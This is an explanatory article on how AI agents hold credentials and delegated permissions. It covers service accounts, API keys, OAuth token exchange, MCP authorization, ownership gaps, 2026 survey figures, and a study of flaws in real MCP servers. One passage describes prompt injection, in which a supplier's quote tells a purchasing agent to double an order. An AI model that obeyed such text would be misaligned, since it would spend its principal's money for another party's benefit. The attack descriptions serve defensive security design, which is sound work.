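# Access control for credentials and delegated permissions held by AI agents

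## The credentials AI agents hold and how access is decided

Access control determines which people and programs may use which data and operations. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as searching a mailbox, changing a customer's record or placing an order. To use other systems, an agent needs credentials, which are secrets or tokens that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. Agents now use accounts, keys and permissions that engineers designed mostly for employees who log in and for programs that make the same few calls every night.

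In a hypothetical example, a company runs a purchasing assistant, an agent that employees ask for supplies in ordinary language. The assistant has a service account (an account that belongs to a program rather than a person) on the company's purchasing system. It has an API key (a fixed secret string that lets a program call a service) for another firm's supplier directory. It also has an OAuth grant to the mailbox of one buyer in the purchasing department. An OAuth grant is a user's or administrator's recorded consent for an application to use specified access, under the OAuth standard. The company has approved orders up to $5,000.

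### From the tool call to the service

Suppose the buyer asks for eight office chairs at the price in last week's quote. The assistant's application, the ordinary code around the model, sends the model this instruction and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and arguments. The model searches the mailbox for the quote, looks up the supplier, then returns a call to a tool that raises orders, with a supplier number, a quantity and a total of $2,400. This call is only structured text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". For tools that the developer defines, the application extracts the arguments, runs the operation and sends the result back, and this loop continues until the model stops returning tool calls. OpenAI documents the same sequence for its models.

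After the model chooses a tool, the application fetches the credential from wherever the company keeps it, attaches it to a web request and sends the request to the purchasing system. The model needs only the tool's name and arguments, so the credential can be kept from it, but this isn't guaranteed. Anthropic also publishes tools that let a model run shell commands and edit files. If the application keeps its key in a readable file, a model with a shell on the same machine can read the key.

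The purchasing system now makes two checks. Authentication establishes whether the credential is genuine and current, and which principal it belongs to. (A principal is a person, program or agent to which a system can grant permission.) Authorization establishes whether that principal may perform the requested action. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) pictures a wall around each protected object, with a door and a guard who checks that something the visitor possesses matches something the guard knows. The purchasing system is the guard for the chair order. It finds that the credential belongs to the assistant's service account, then looks up whether that account may raise orders. If it may, the system records the order and the application passes the confirmation back to the model.

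Web services report authentication and authorization failures with different error codes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026), is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A company can put an MCP server in front of its purchasing system, and any agent application with an MCP client can then call the server's tools. Under the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the server returns error 401 when the token is missing, invalid or expired, and error 403 when the token is valid but does not cover the operation. Error 401 is officially labeled "Unauthorized", although it reports an authentication failure. The MCP server also needs its own credential for the purchasing system. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, noted that MCP had not fully standardized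 this step and that developers often designed their own solutions.

The enforcement point is the component that allows or refuses a request before it takes effect. If the company has written the $5,000 limit only into the model's instructions, the model will probably follow it, but no component refuses a $6,000 order if it doesn't. If the limit is in the application's code, the application refuses the order before sending it. If the limit is in the purchasing system, that system refuses the order whoever sends it, including someone who has copied the service account's key and bypassed the assistant.

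### What each credential proves

An administrator of the purchasing system creates the service account and decides what it may do. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* explains that an application authenticated as a service account on that platform can access everything the account can, whatever its current task. The application can prove that it acts as the account by presenting an access token, a usually short-lived credential for calling a service. On Google Cloud, the token expires after one hour by default. To get tokens, the application may hold a service account key, a private cryptographic key that it uses to sign its token requests. The key never expires by default. Google advises against setting expiry times in production, because an expired key could bring down a working system, and recommends replacing keys regularly instead. The purchasing system's log shows the service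 account as the caller, and doesn't show the buyer who wanted the chairs unless the application adds the name.

The firm that runs the supplier directory issues the API key, which proves little more than that the caller has the string. Google Cloud's *Manage API keys* explains that a standard key ties a request to a project for billing and quotas but identifies no principal, so the platform's permission system cannot check whether the caller may perform the operation. Google Cloud's *Why and when to use API keys* says that developers cannot use them for secure authorization. New keys are also unrestricted, so anyone can use them from anywhere until a developer limits them, for instance to certain server addresses. An API key usually works until somebody deletes or replaces it. The directory's operator can tell from the key alone that a request counts against the company's account, but not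 whether the assistant, a developer's laptop or a thief sent it. That may be good enough for looking up suppliers' addresses, but it would be a poor way to control who can raise orders.

OAuth exists because people used to give applications their passwords. Hardt (2012) explains in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* that the application had to store the password, that it gained far wider access than it needed, and that the owner could not cut off one application without cutting off all of them. OAuth replaces the password with a token that has a limited lifetime and a limited scope, which states the kinds of operation the token allows, such as reading mail but not sending it. The standard defines four roles. In the example, the buyer is the resource owner, who can grant access to the mailbox, and the assistant's application is the client. The mail provider's sign-in service is the authorization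 server, which issues tokens, and the mail service is the resource server, which accepts them.

Usually, the application sends the buyer's browser to the sign-in service, where the buyer signs in and consents. The sign-in service then sends the browser back to the application with a code. The application exchanges the code for an access token, which it presents to the mail service. The assistant never handles the buyer's password. Because access tokens expire quickly, the sign-in service may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens. Microsoft's refresh tokens last 90 days by default (24 hours for single-page web applications), and each use returns a new refresh token. An assistant that checks the mailbox every week can therefore keep reading it long after the buyer has forgotten giving consent.

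Microsoft binds each refresh token to a combination of user and client, so this kind of mailbox request can be traced to both the buyer and the assistant. Requests made with the assistant's other credentials can't be traced to both. South distinguishes authenticating an agent's software from authenticating the human it acts for and capturing what that human meant to delegate. The service account identifies only the software, and the API key, strictly speaking, doesn't identify the software or the human.

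### Least privilege, complete mediation and the form of the rules

Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial is also the source of two principles that security engineers still use to judge such arrangements. Least privilege means that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Complete mediation is the principle that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder infer from this that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that designers should be sceptical of shortcuts that remember the result of an earlier check, since permission may have changed. They offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation means that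 part of the design deserves a careful look.

The purchasing assistant's mailbox token violates least privilege if it opens all of the buyer's mail when the assistant needs only suppliers' quotes. The supplier directory cannot fully satisfy complete mediation if its API key works like Google's standard keys, which don't identify a principal whose authority the directory could check. MCP's specification comes closer, because it requires the client to send a token with every web request and the server to verify that the token was meant for that server. But the specification makes authorization as a whole optional. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a measurement of 7,973 live remote MCP servers in which two in five exposed tools without authentication.

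An access check on one action does not determine whether an agent may take the next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. An assistant allowed to read a supplier's quote, for example, may not be allowed to forward it to that supplier's competitor.

The guard commonly applies two kinds of rules. Role-based access control attaches permissions to a job function. The company gives the role of purchasing clerk the right to raise orders, then assigns the service account to that role. Attribute-based access control checks properties of the request and its circumstances, so that an order passes if its total is at most $5,000 and the supplier is on the approved list. Roles are easier to administer across thousands of accounts, while attributes can express a limit that depends on the order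 itself. According to Wei and Xiong, both kinds rely on assumptions that agents can violate. Role-based control relies on the code acting under a role to behave as expected, and attribute rules usually treat each decision as self-contained. An assistant buying $9,000 worth of chairs could therefore raise two orders of $4,500, and each would pass.

### When a model chooses the actions

A conventional reordering program might compare the stock of chairs with a threshold and, when stock ran low, send one kind of order to one supplier. An auditor could read the code and list every call the program would ever make. For the assistant, the auditor can list the available tools but can't list the calls in advance. Zhou and Zhang explain that a conventional system's call graph (the map of which part calls which) is in its code, while an agent assembles its sequence of steps at run time from text that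 mixes instructions with outside material. Asked for chairs, the assistant might use last week's quote. Or, if its mailbox grant covers sending, it might email three suppliers for new prices, which tells all three what the company is about to buy. Both plans get the chairs, but they need different permissions. Wei and Xiong conclude that one has to judge least privilege for a whole plan, because permissions that exactly fit the round of emails are still excessive if the old quote would have been enough.

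The instructions are also less definite. South observes that a click on an order button is a clear, auditable sign of what the user wants. An agent may instead receive a scanned invoice with a voice command, or a long email thread with a line of instruction at the top, and must infer how much the user has authorized.

An agent can also be misled by prompt injection, which is text in the material it reads that causes it to follow someone else's instructions. A supplier's quote might contain a line telling the purchasing assistant to double the quantity. If the assistant obeyed, its order would have a valid credential and be within the limit, so it would pass both of the purchasing system's checks. Under Zhou and Zhang's principle that information may influence a decision without granting authority, the assistant can use the price in the quote but cannot treat the quote as approval for a purchase.

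Researchers disagree about how much agents change access control. South regards an agent that calls outside services as essentially a client application, and judges that existing OAuth frameworks work well within a single organization's systems when the agent works synchronously, while the user is present. Wei and Xiong argue that sixty years of access-control design assumed that trusted code fixed the set of possible requests, and that agents break this assumption. Both can be right, because the access check stays the same while the assurance from reading the code is lost. The purchasing system checks requests from a script and a model in the same way, and rejects any order that the account may not raise. But a script whose account could delete supplier records was unlikely to delete any if its code contained no line that did so, whereas an agent's model may call any operation that the credential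 permits and some tool exposes.

Developers can take back part of that choice by following OpenAI's advice to pass arguments the application already knows in code, rather than making the model fill them in. If the purchasing assistant's code set the delivery address, no text in an email could change it through the order-raising tool. The rest of the problem remains open. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asked industry how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions it will need to take.

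### The governance gap

The example so far has assumed that somebody at the company chose the assistant's permissions, could list them and could take them away, but this may not be true. A governance gap is access that an agent can use but that no named owner has approved, that no named owner can see, or that no named owner can withdraw. For example, an administrator may have approved the service account without knowing how many copies of its key exist. A gap can exist without a break-in, even when every credential is genuine and every check passes. The company can look for gaps in the purchasing assistant's access by asking five questions.

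1. Who owns the access? The administrator who set up the service account has changed jobs, and nobody has taken over the decision whether the assistant should keep it.
2. On whose behalf does the assistant use it? A colleague who has no right to the buyer's mail asks about a delivery, and the assistant answers from the buyer's mailbox.
3. How wide is it? The service account can edit suppliers' bank details, although the assistant's job is to raise orders.
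4. Whom does it serve? A line in a supplier's quote doubles the quantity, and the assistant spends the company's money to the supplier's advantage.
5. When does it end? The buyer moves to another department and stops using the assistant, but the assistant goes on checking the mailbox and renewing its refresh token, and the API key has no end date at all.

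## Ownership: who answers for an agent's access

A credential has an owner only if a named person approved it, knows its purpose, reviews it and can revoke it. A manager who approved a credential two years ago and hasn't looked at it since isn't its owner. Nor is a security engineer who can disable every account in the company but doesn't know what this one is for. A department can't be the owner, because when the record lists only "IT", everyone in IT can assume that a colleague is looking after the account.

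### How a service account loses its owner

Suppose the purchasing assistant's service account is older than the assistant. An administrator created the account for a nightly program that reordered stock and updated suppliers' details. The administrator recorded that purpose in the company's list of accounts, reviewed the account once a year, and could switch it off at any time.

Two years later, developers built the assistant to a tight deadline. They needed an account that could raise orders, found this one's key in the nightly program's settings and copied it. The account kept the same name and permissions in the purchasing system. The administrator never heard about the copy and soon moved to another job. The reminder for the next yearly review went to the administrator's old mailbox, nobody answered it, and the account stayed active.

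No one owned the assistant's access from the moment the developers copied the key, even though the administrator still worked at the company. The administrator had approved a nightly program, not an agent, and no longer knew everything the account was used for. Switching off the account would have stopped both the assistant and the nightly reordering. When the administrator left, the nightly program had no owner either. The yearly review could have fixed this, but the reviewer would have had to compare the account's recent orders with its recorded purpose. Asking whether the company still needed the account would probably not have revealed the problem, because the company did still need it.

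### Shared, orphaned and unregistered access

Access is shared when several programs or people use one credential, orphaned when its owner has left and nobody has taken over, and unregistered when the company has no record of it. The assistant's service account is now both shared and orphaned, though the company still has a record of it. Unregistered access often has an active owner, such as an employee who set it up last week and knows exactly what it does, but nobody else knows it exists. The company can fix shared access by giving each program its own credential, and orphaned access by appointing a new owner, but only if it knows the access exists.

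Much unregistered access comes from employees who connect agents themselves. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports on data from Nudge Security, which sells software for tracking employees' use of AI and other online tools. Most of the links Nudge found between AI tools and business systems were OAuth grants, which an employee creates by clicking "allow". The data then passes directly between two cloud services and never crosses the company's network, where a security team might see it.

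Other agents come with software the company already has. Makers of project trackers, customer databases and automation tools now let any employee build an agent inside the product. Some products give each agent its own account, but agents often use their creator's OAuth grant or API key, or a shared team connection. If the buyer built a second agent in the project tracker to chase late deliveries, that agent could reach whatever the buyer's connection could reach, and the logs would attribute its actions to the buyer. Security software on the buyer's laptop would miss the agent because it runs on the tracker's servers, and the company's central sign-in system would list no new account. The company approved the project tracker, perhaps years before it had agents, but only the buyer approved this agent.

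Among Nudge's customers with at least one agent, the median organization had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. More than half had agents on two or more platforms, each with its own administration page and way of setting permissions. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey (2026), 82% of enterprises had agents they didn't know about.

### Inventories and rotation

To support ownership, an inventory has to list credentials as well as agents, since the purchasing assistant alone has three. For each credential, it should give the owner and a deputy, the purpose, every program that uses it, where the company keeps the secret, the next review date and the steps for ending access. Some events should trigger an earlier review, especially the owner's departure or a new program starting to use the credential. If nobody confirms an account by the review date, the company should respond, for example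 by warning its known users and then suspending it. Suspension is inconvenient but usually brings an owner forward.

Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one and disabling the old one. An administrator issues a second key, installs it in every program that used the first, checks that they all work and deletes the first. This requires an inventory that lists every program using the key. If it lists only the nightly program, the assistant will stop working when the old key is deleted, though the failure would at least reveal the copied key. Google advises against expiry dates on working keys because they can cause the same kind of outage. Rotation also doesn't settle whether the access should exist. A company can replace a key every 90 days for an account that nobody owns.

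### What the 2026 surveys asked

Three surveys and Nudge's data, all from 2026, give some indication of how common these problems are. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) summarizes a survey by SANS, a security training and research organization. Baron's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Aembit, which sells access management for agents. Pogorelec's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (2026) describes a survey by Postman, which makes software for developing APIs (the interfaces through which programs call a service).

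| Source | Who paid or supplied the data | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SANS Institute | Sponsors paid, but had no part in the design or analysis | Over 500 security professionals, 85% of respondents in the US |
| Baron (Cloud Security Alliance) | Aembit paid and helped write the questions | 228 IT and security professionals, online, January 2026 |
| Pogorelec (Postman) | Postman ran its own survey | Nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives |
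| Markovic (Nudge Security) | Nudge's own product recorded the activity | Nudge's customers, with no questionnaire |

SANS found that 76% of organizations reported growth in non-human identities, which are accounts and credentials that belong to programs, such as service accounts and API keys. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*, presents this as a 76% increase caused by agents, but the survey answers support neither the size nor the cause. SANS also found that about three-quarters of organizations (73% in its own summary, 74% in the press) use "agentic AI or automations that require credentials". That category would include a nightly reordering script, but Rubrik's *2026 SANS Report* (2026), a security vendor's page offering the survey for download, gives the same 73% as the share "deploying autonomous AI agents".

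Journalists most often repeated that 92% of organizations fail to rotate these credentials every 90 days, a figure that needs even more care. SANS's summary describes the 92% as organizations that don't rotate the majority of their credentials that often, and adds that only 8% rotate more than 75% of them. Since the two figures add up to 100%, the 92% appears to include every organization outside the top group, even one that rotates 70% of its credentials each quarter, which is a majority. *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) gives the more useful figure that 59% rotate fewer than half of their credentials quarterly. Another 15% don't know their rate, according to Infosecurity Magazine, which leaves about 18% between half and three-quarters if the groups don't overlap. The headline of SC Media's *Survey* omits the 90-day period and says only that 92% "fail to rotate machine credentials".

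SANS asked about all non-human credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance asked how often organizations rotate or refresh the credentials that AI agents use, and got quite different answers. Of its respondents, 20% said continuously or per use, 17% said daily or weekly, 21% said monthly or less often, and 9% said rarely or never. The largest group, 33%, was unsure. So the SANS figure is a poor guide to agents, some of which already run on short-lived tokens. Some of the unsure respondents may have had nothing to rotate, since 18% of the sample reported using no agents and may still have answered the later questions.

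In the survey, 28% of respondents said security teams are primarily responsible for deciding how agents authenticate and reach systems, 21% said development or engineering, 19% said IT and 9% said identity teams. Only 9% reported no clear owner. These answers come from different organizations, so the spread shows that companies give the job to different teams. It doesn't support Baron's inference, under the heading "No Single Team Owns AI Agent Identity and Access", that responsibility is fragmented within each company. Because the question was about teams, the results also don't show how many companies have a named person responsible for each credential.

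Baron's report also says that 68% of organizations cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. That figure counts everyone who gave any answer other than "very clearly". In the same survey, 69% agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's action to its context or initiator.

In Postman's survey, fewer than a quarter of respondents' organizations keep a list of the agents they run, and 9% have a process for retiring one. About four in ten respondents have not decided what credentials an agent should hold or how it should identify itself, and three in ten let agents use the same credentials as any other program. Sharing credentials was more common at companies that call themselves "API-first" because they design the interface before the software around it (43.2%) than at companies that aren't API-first at all (23.0%), although the API-first companies were also more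 likely to name an owner for each agent. They also run many more agents, which may explain the difference, since a company without agents can't report that its agents share credentials.

### What these surveys can show

Security professionals who worry about agents may be more likely to answer a survey about them, which would skew the results. A large sample doesn't correct for this. Postman's survey had nearly 9,000 responses, so chance variation is very small, but its percentages would still be skewed if API enthusiasts were more likely to reply. With 228 respondents, chance alone could move a figure such as 43% by about six points either way, even in a random sample.

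Sponsors have an interest too. *Enterprises* (Chehab, 2026) recommends Passport, Postman's product for governing agents' API access, to companies that hand out too many keys. Strata Identity and Zenity commissioned further Cloud Security Alliance surveys on agents in 2026. A sponsor can influence which questions a survey includes and how it words them, though this doesn't make the answers false. Aembit's survey presented the statement that agents often receive more access than they need, and 74% of respondents agreed, 53% only "somewhat". This shows that the opinion is common among people who work in the field, but it doesn't measure agents' actual permissions.

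Nudge avoids the weaknesses of self-reporting because it observed connections instead of asking about them. But its customers may differ from other companies, since they had already bought software to find such connections. Its count also leaves out any connections the software didn't detect.

The surveys are more convincing where different methods produce similar results. In Baron's survey, which allowed several answers, 36% said agents have their own identity, 43% said they use a shared service account and 31% said they run under a human user's identity. Postman found that about a third of companies give every agent its own identity. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 21.9% for organizations that treat agents as independent principals. The questions differ, but separate identities for agents are evidently not yet the norm. None of these surveys compares companies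 that have named owners with similar companies that don't, so they can't show how much harm ownership prevents.

### One more service account, or a new kind of principal?

Security specialists disagree about whether a company can govern an agent as another service account or must treat it as a new kind of principal, with its own identity and a named sponsor. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026), AI magnifies problems that service accounts and API keys already had, such as missing owners and credentials that nobody retires, rather than introducing an entirely new identity paradigm. On this view, companies mostly need to apply their existing rules, but with better tools, because the old tools were built for slower and less autonomous systems.

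Bradshaw (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* that service accounts are designed for fixed programs with known behavior, while an agent plans, combines tools and responds to circumstances. Bradshaw argues that a service account alone doesn't record who sponsors the agent, what it has a mandate to do, how independently it may act or what evidence it must leave. Otsuka and colleagues go further and conclude that companies can't extend identity systems built for humans to agents, and that engineers must design agent identity from first principles, because an agent has no body, no legal standing and no stable behavior.

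Ordinary rules for service accounts already forbid developers to copy another program's key and require a successor for a departing owner. Had the company followed them, the purchasing assistant would have had its own service account and a current owner. In Bradshaw's example, also invented, a procurement assistant using a reused service account places orders beyond its authority and changes suppliers' bank details. Bradshaw blames, among other things, the missing sponsor, overly broad permissions and long-lived credentials. An auditor of conventional service accounts would have objected to all three.

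The argument from first principles is weaker than it looks, because most of it compares agents with humans. The nightly reordering program has no body or legal standing either, and companies have managed such programs for decades. The assistant's unstable behavior does distinguish it from the nightly program, but a new kind of identity wouldn't make that behavior stable. Otsuka and colleagues themselves observe that credentials for running software prove which process is calling but don't guarantee what it will do next.

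Still, the assistant exposes a weakness in existing practice. The owner of the nightly program can read its code and know what the approval covers. The assistant's developers could give it a tool for renewing contracts, rewrite its instructions or replace its model, and its service account would look the same if it already had the necessary permissions. Otsuka and colleagues count an agent's instructions, tools and credentials as part of its identity, and all of them can change. The owner's approval should therefore specify the version of the assistant it covers, and a change to the tools, instructions or model should trigger a review.

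Bradshaw's demand for a business sponsor also makes sense here. The administrator of the purchasing system can confirm that the account works and has the right permissions, but the head of purchasing should decide whether software chooses the company's suppliers, and should be named as the person who accepts that risk. For a program that reorders the same toner from the same firm, a technical owner may be enough.

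The case for a separate identity is strongest for the buyer's second agent, the one in the project tracker. Rules for service accounts can't govern it, because it has no service account. Until the company gives it its own identity, nobody can review or end its access separately from the buyer's. Defenders of existing practice can accept this change. Hale (2026), in *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition*, recommends both reframing familiar methods and giving agents their own identities, and Bradshaw concedes that the label in the company's directory matters less than the controls attached to it. A dedicated service account with a business sponsor and a record of the agent's configuration would satisfy most of what both sides ask for. A special category for agents would make them easier to list and could make the sponsor's name a required field, but it wouldn't keep that name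 current, since sponsors can change jobs as easily as administrators.

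## Delegation: how permission passes from a user to an agent and onward

When an AI assistant places an order for a buyer, the purchasing system's log omits the buyer if the assistant uses a service account, and omits the assistant if it uses the buyer's login. Delegation means passing on part of one's permission so that the record shows both who gave it and who acts. This is harder when permission passes through several steps, as when an agent calls a server that calls another service, or gives parts of its job to other agents.

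### Impersonation and delegation in the log

Suppose the company has given the assistant its own account, and the purchasing system now accepts tokens from the company's sign-in service. When the assistant raises the order for eight chairs, the log entry depends on whether and how it used the buyer's permission.

| How the assistant acts | Entry in the purchasing system's log |
|---|---|
| On its own behalf | purchasing-assistant created order 7315, $2,400 |
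| By impersonating the buyer | buyer created order 7315, $2,400 |
| With permission delegated by the buyer | purchasing-assistant, for buyer, created order 7315, $2,400 |

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines impersonation and delegation. An agent that impersonates a buyer has all the buyer's rights within a defined context, and the purchasing system cannot distinguish the agent from the buyer. An agent with delegated permission keeps its own identity, and the system treats it as the buyer's representative.

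The sign-in service can limit impersonation to one kind of operation, a few minutes or a single use, and may keep its own record that the assistant was involved. But if eighty chairs were ordered by mistake, an investigator would have to find that record and match it to the purchasing log to learn whether the buyer or the assistant placed the order.

Delegation also lets the company set stricter rules for the agent than for the person. It might allow the buyer to place orders up to $20,000 but limit the assistant to $5,000. The purchasing system can apply the lower limit only if the request shows that it comes from the assistant. Under impersonation, the request would appear to come from the buyer, and the system would allow up to $20,000.

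### Token exchange step by step

RFC 8693 describes how an application can exchange tokens it already has for a new one for use with a particular service. The exchange for the chair order would go as follows.

1. The buyer signs in and asks for chairs. The assistant's application now has a token that identifies the buyer, which the standard calls the subject token.
2. The application obtains a token that identifies the assistant, called the actor token.
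3. The application sends both tokens to the sign-in service, along with the name of the service it wants to call and the scope it needs. It should also prove its own identity at this point. If the sign-in service doesn't insist on that, anyone who steals the buyer's token can trade it for others.
4. The sign-in service checks that both tokens are valid and that its policy lets the assistant act for this buyer. The subject token may contain a "may_act" entry that names the assistant as eligible to do so.
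5. The sign-in service issues a new token that identifies the buyer as the subject and the assistant as the actor.
6. The application presents the new token to the purchasing system with the order.

The new token is often a JSON Web Token, usually a signed list of named values called claims. Decoded, the assistant's token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-sign-in",
  "aud": "purchasing-system",
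  "exp": 1796637600,
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "sub": "buyer",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-assistant" }
}
```

The "iss" claim gives the issuer, and "aud" gives the audience, the service that should accept the token. The "exp" claim gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:00 UTC on December 7, 2026. The "sub" claim identifies the buyer, whose permission the assistant is using, and "act" identifies the assistant. The token doesn't include the $5,000 limit because the scope covers only the kind of operation, so the purchasing system has to apply the limit from its own rules.

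An application can use token exchange and still impersonate the buyer. If it sends only the subject token, the new token will identify only the buyer. Even if it also sends an actor token, the sign-in service decides whether to put both identities in the new token. A developer who wants delegation therefore has to check the issued token for an "act" claim.

It is also easy to ask for too much in one exchange, because a request that lists several scopes and several services asks for every scope at every service. Suppose the assistant needs to read records in the supplier directory and create them in the purchasing system. A single token for both would also let it create records in the directory, if the directory recognizes that scope. Using a separate exchange for each service avoids this problem.

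The exchange doesn't normally cancel the tokens used in it, so the application still has the buyer's original token, with whatever permission it carried. The standard allows the new token to be narrower than the old one but doesn't require it.

### Earlier actors in a chain

Suppose the assistant passes the order to a second agent that specializes in furniture, and this agent exchanges the token again. The buyer is still the subject, but the "act" claim now contains another "act" claim:

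```json
"act": {
  "sub": "furniture-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-assistant" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and each deeper level holds the actor before it. An investigator can see from this that the buyer asked the assistant, and the assistant asked the furniture agent.

However, the purchasing system must not use the earlier steps to decide access. Jones and colleagues specify that a service must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and that earlier actors are "informational only". If the company lost confidence in the assistant and wanted to block every order it had a part in, a purchasing system that follows the standard couldn't do this by searching the nested claims. The sign-in service could do it by refusing to exchange the assistant's tokens. An advantage of this division of work is that the purchasing system needs rules only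 for the agents that call it, not for every route a request might take.

The purchasing system also has to trust that the sign-in service recorded the history correctly, because in the basic standard earlier actors don't sign their own entries. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating a chain over successive exchanges. If the furniture agent belonged to another firm whose sign-in service dropped earlier actors, the history would omit the assistant from then on.

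Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth 2.0 handles one step of delegation well but lacks a way to chain several steps. This is a fair description of what a service can verify or enforce, but a little too harsh about what engineers can record, because nested claims do record a chain.

### MCP and tokens for a single server

Many agents reach other services through MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the protocol's fifth specification release, dated July 28, 2026, and reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP software development kits.

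In that release, a protected MCP server acts as an OAuth resource server and may run alongside the authorization server that issues its tokens. The rules apply to servers that clients reach over the web. When the agent's application starts a server on its own machine and communicates with it directly, the specification recommends taking credentials from the local environment instead, so none of the following protections apply.

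The specification uses another standard, *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707), to tie each token to one server. The client must include a "resource" parameter with the address of the MCP server it will call, both when it requests permission and when it requests the token. The authorization server can then limit the token to that server, and the MCP server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it.

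Suppose the purchasing assistant uses two MCP servers, one for the company's purchasing system and one that another firm runs for its supplier directory. Each time the assistant looks up a supplier, it sends the directory's server a token. If that token also worked at the purchasing server, a dishonest employee at the other firm could copy it and create purchase orders. An audience restriction would make the purchasing server refuse the token. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that this binding works only when the authorization server supports it. Clients must send the parameter requesting it either way. If the authorization server ignores the parameter, the MCP server must verify in some other way that the token was meant for it, or reject the request.

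The specification prohibits the MCP server in front of the purchasing system from forwarding the assistant's token when it calls that system, though forwarding would be the easiest method. The server must use a separate token from the authorization server that protects the purchasing system. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for banning this forwarding, which it calls "token passthrough". The purchasing system's log may attribute the request to the wrong caller. A thief with a stolen token can use an MCP server that doesn't validate tokens as a relay for extracting data. A client whose token works on both the MCP server and the purchasing system can also bypass the MCP server's controls. If the company had put the $5,000 limit only in the MCP server, the assistant's application could use the same token to send a $6,000 order straight to the purchasing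 system.

Following the rule against forwarding a client's token doesn't guarantee delegation. An MCP server could use one service account for all its calls to the purchasing system, and the log would then show every order as coming from the server, without identifying the buyer or the assistant. The server could preserve both identities through token exchange, which RFC 8693 describes for this situation, but the core MCP specification doesn't require it. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026), whose authors work for a company that sells agent security software, likewise finds that the July specification doesn't narrow permission at each step or record a chain of agents.

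Permission can also grow during a task. When a token's scope is too narrow for an operation, the server should respond with the scopes needed, and the client should usually request a new token covering both those and the scopes it requested before. This saves the user from repeated consent pages, but the token's scope tends to widen over a long task.

### Flaws in real MCP servers

A specification protects only the servers that follow it. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the measurement of 7,973 live remote MCP servers mentioned earlier. This is a different team from the Zhou and Zhang who surveyed agent access control. The researchers searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for devices and services on the internet, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one the message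 that opens an MCP connection and kept those that answered correctly. Two researchers checked 100 of the results by hand and found one mistake.

Besides the 3,233 servers (40.55%) without authentication, 2,312 used a fixed token or API key, and 2,428 used OAuth. Most of the unauthenticated servers that the team sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one was an internal customer database that anyone could query, with more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses.

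The researchers next looked for flaws in the OAuth servers. They considered only the 1,118 that offered dynamic client registration, which lets an application register itself with the authorization server without an administrator's help. After they removed duplicates, broken servers and others they couldn't test, 119 remained. They connected to these with an ordinary MCP client, recorded the traffic and checked it for missing protections. They also sent altered requests to see whether the servers would accept them, and confirmed each finding by hand.

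Many of the flaws concern the code that the authorization server sends to a client's return address and that the client then exchanges for an access token. A protection called PKCE makes a stolen code useless without a one-time secret that the client generates. The client sends a value derived from the secret with its first request, and sends the secret itself only when it exchanges the code.

| What the server does wrong | Servers affected (of 119) |
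|---|---|
| Lets anyone register a client with any return address | 114 |
| Accepts requests without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 |
| Doesn't show the return address on the consent page | 72 |
| Accepts a return address that doesn't match the registered one | 28 |
| Accepts a client identifier that nobody registered | 12 |
| Requires PKCE from the agent's client but doesn't use it with the service behind the server | 12 |
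| Keeps the final return address in a field that an attacker can edit | 7 |
| Accepts the same code twice | 6 |
| Omits the random value that ties a response to its request, or makes it predictable | 3 |

All 119 servers had at least one flaw. The paper reports 325 flaws in total, but its counts for the nine types add up to 335.

The most common flaw lets an attacker trick a buyer into granting access to the buyer's account. The attacker registers a client whose return address is the attacker's own website, then sends the buyer a link to the genuine authorization server. The buyer recognizes the service and consents. The authorization server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can use whatever the buyer's account can reach through the MCP server. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the process and knows the secret. The token is a valid record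 of the buyer's consent, even though it delegates the buyer's permission to the attacker.

All 119 servers in the sample had a flaw, but this result can't be generalized to all MCP servers. The sample contained only servers with dynamic registration, so it provides little evidence about the 1,310 OAuth servers that didn't offer it. The researchers also had to leave out 316 servers because they couldn't get past strict company access controls, and those servers are probably better protected than average. Their search couldn't find servers on private networks.

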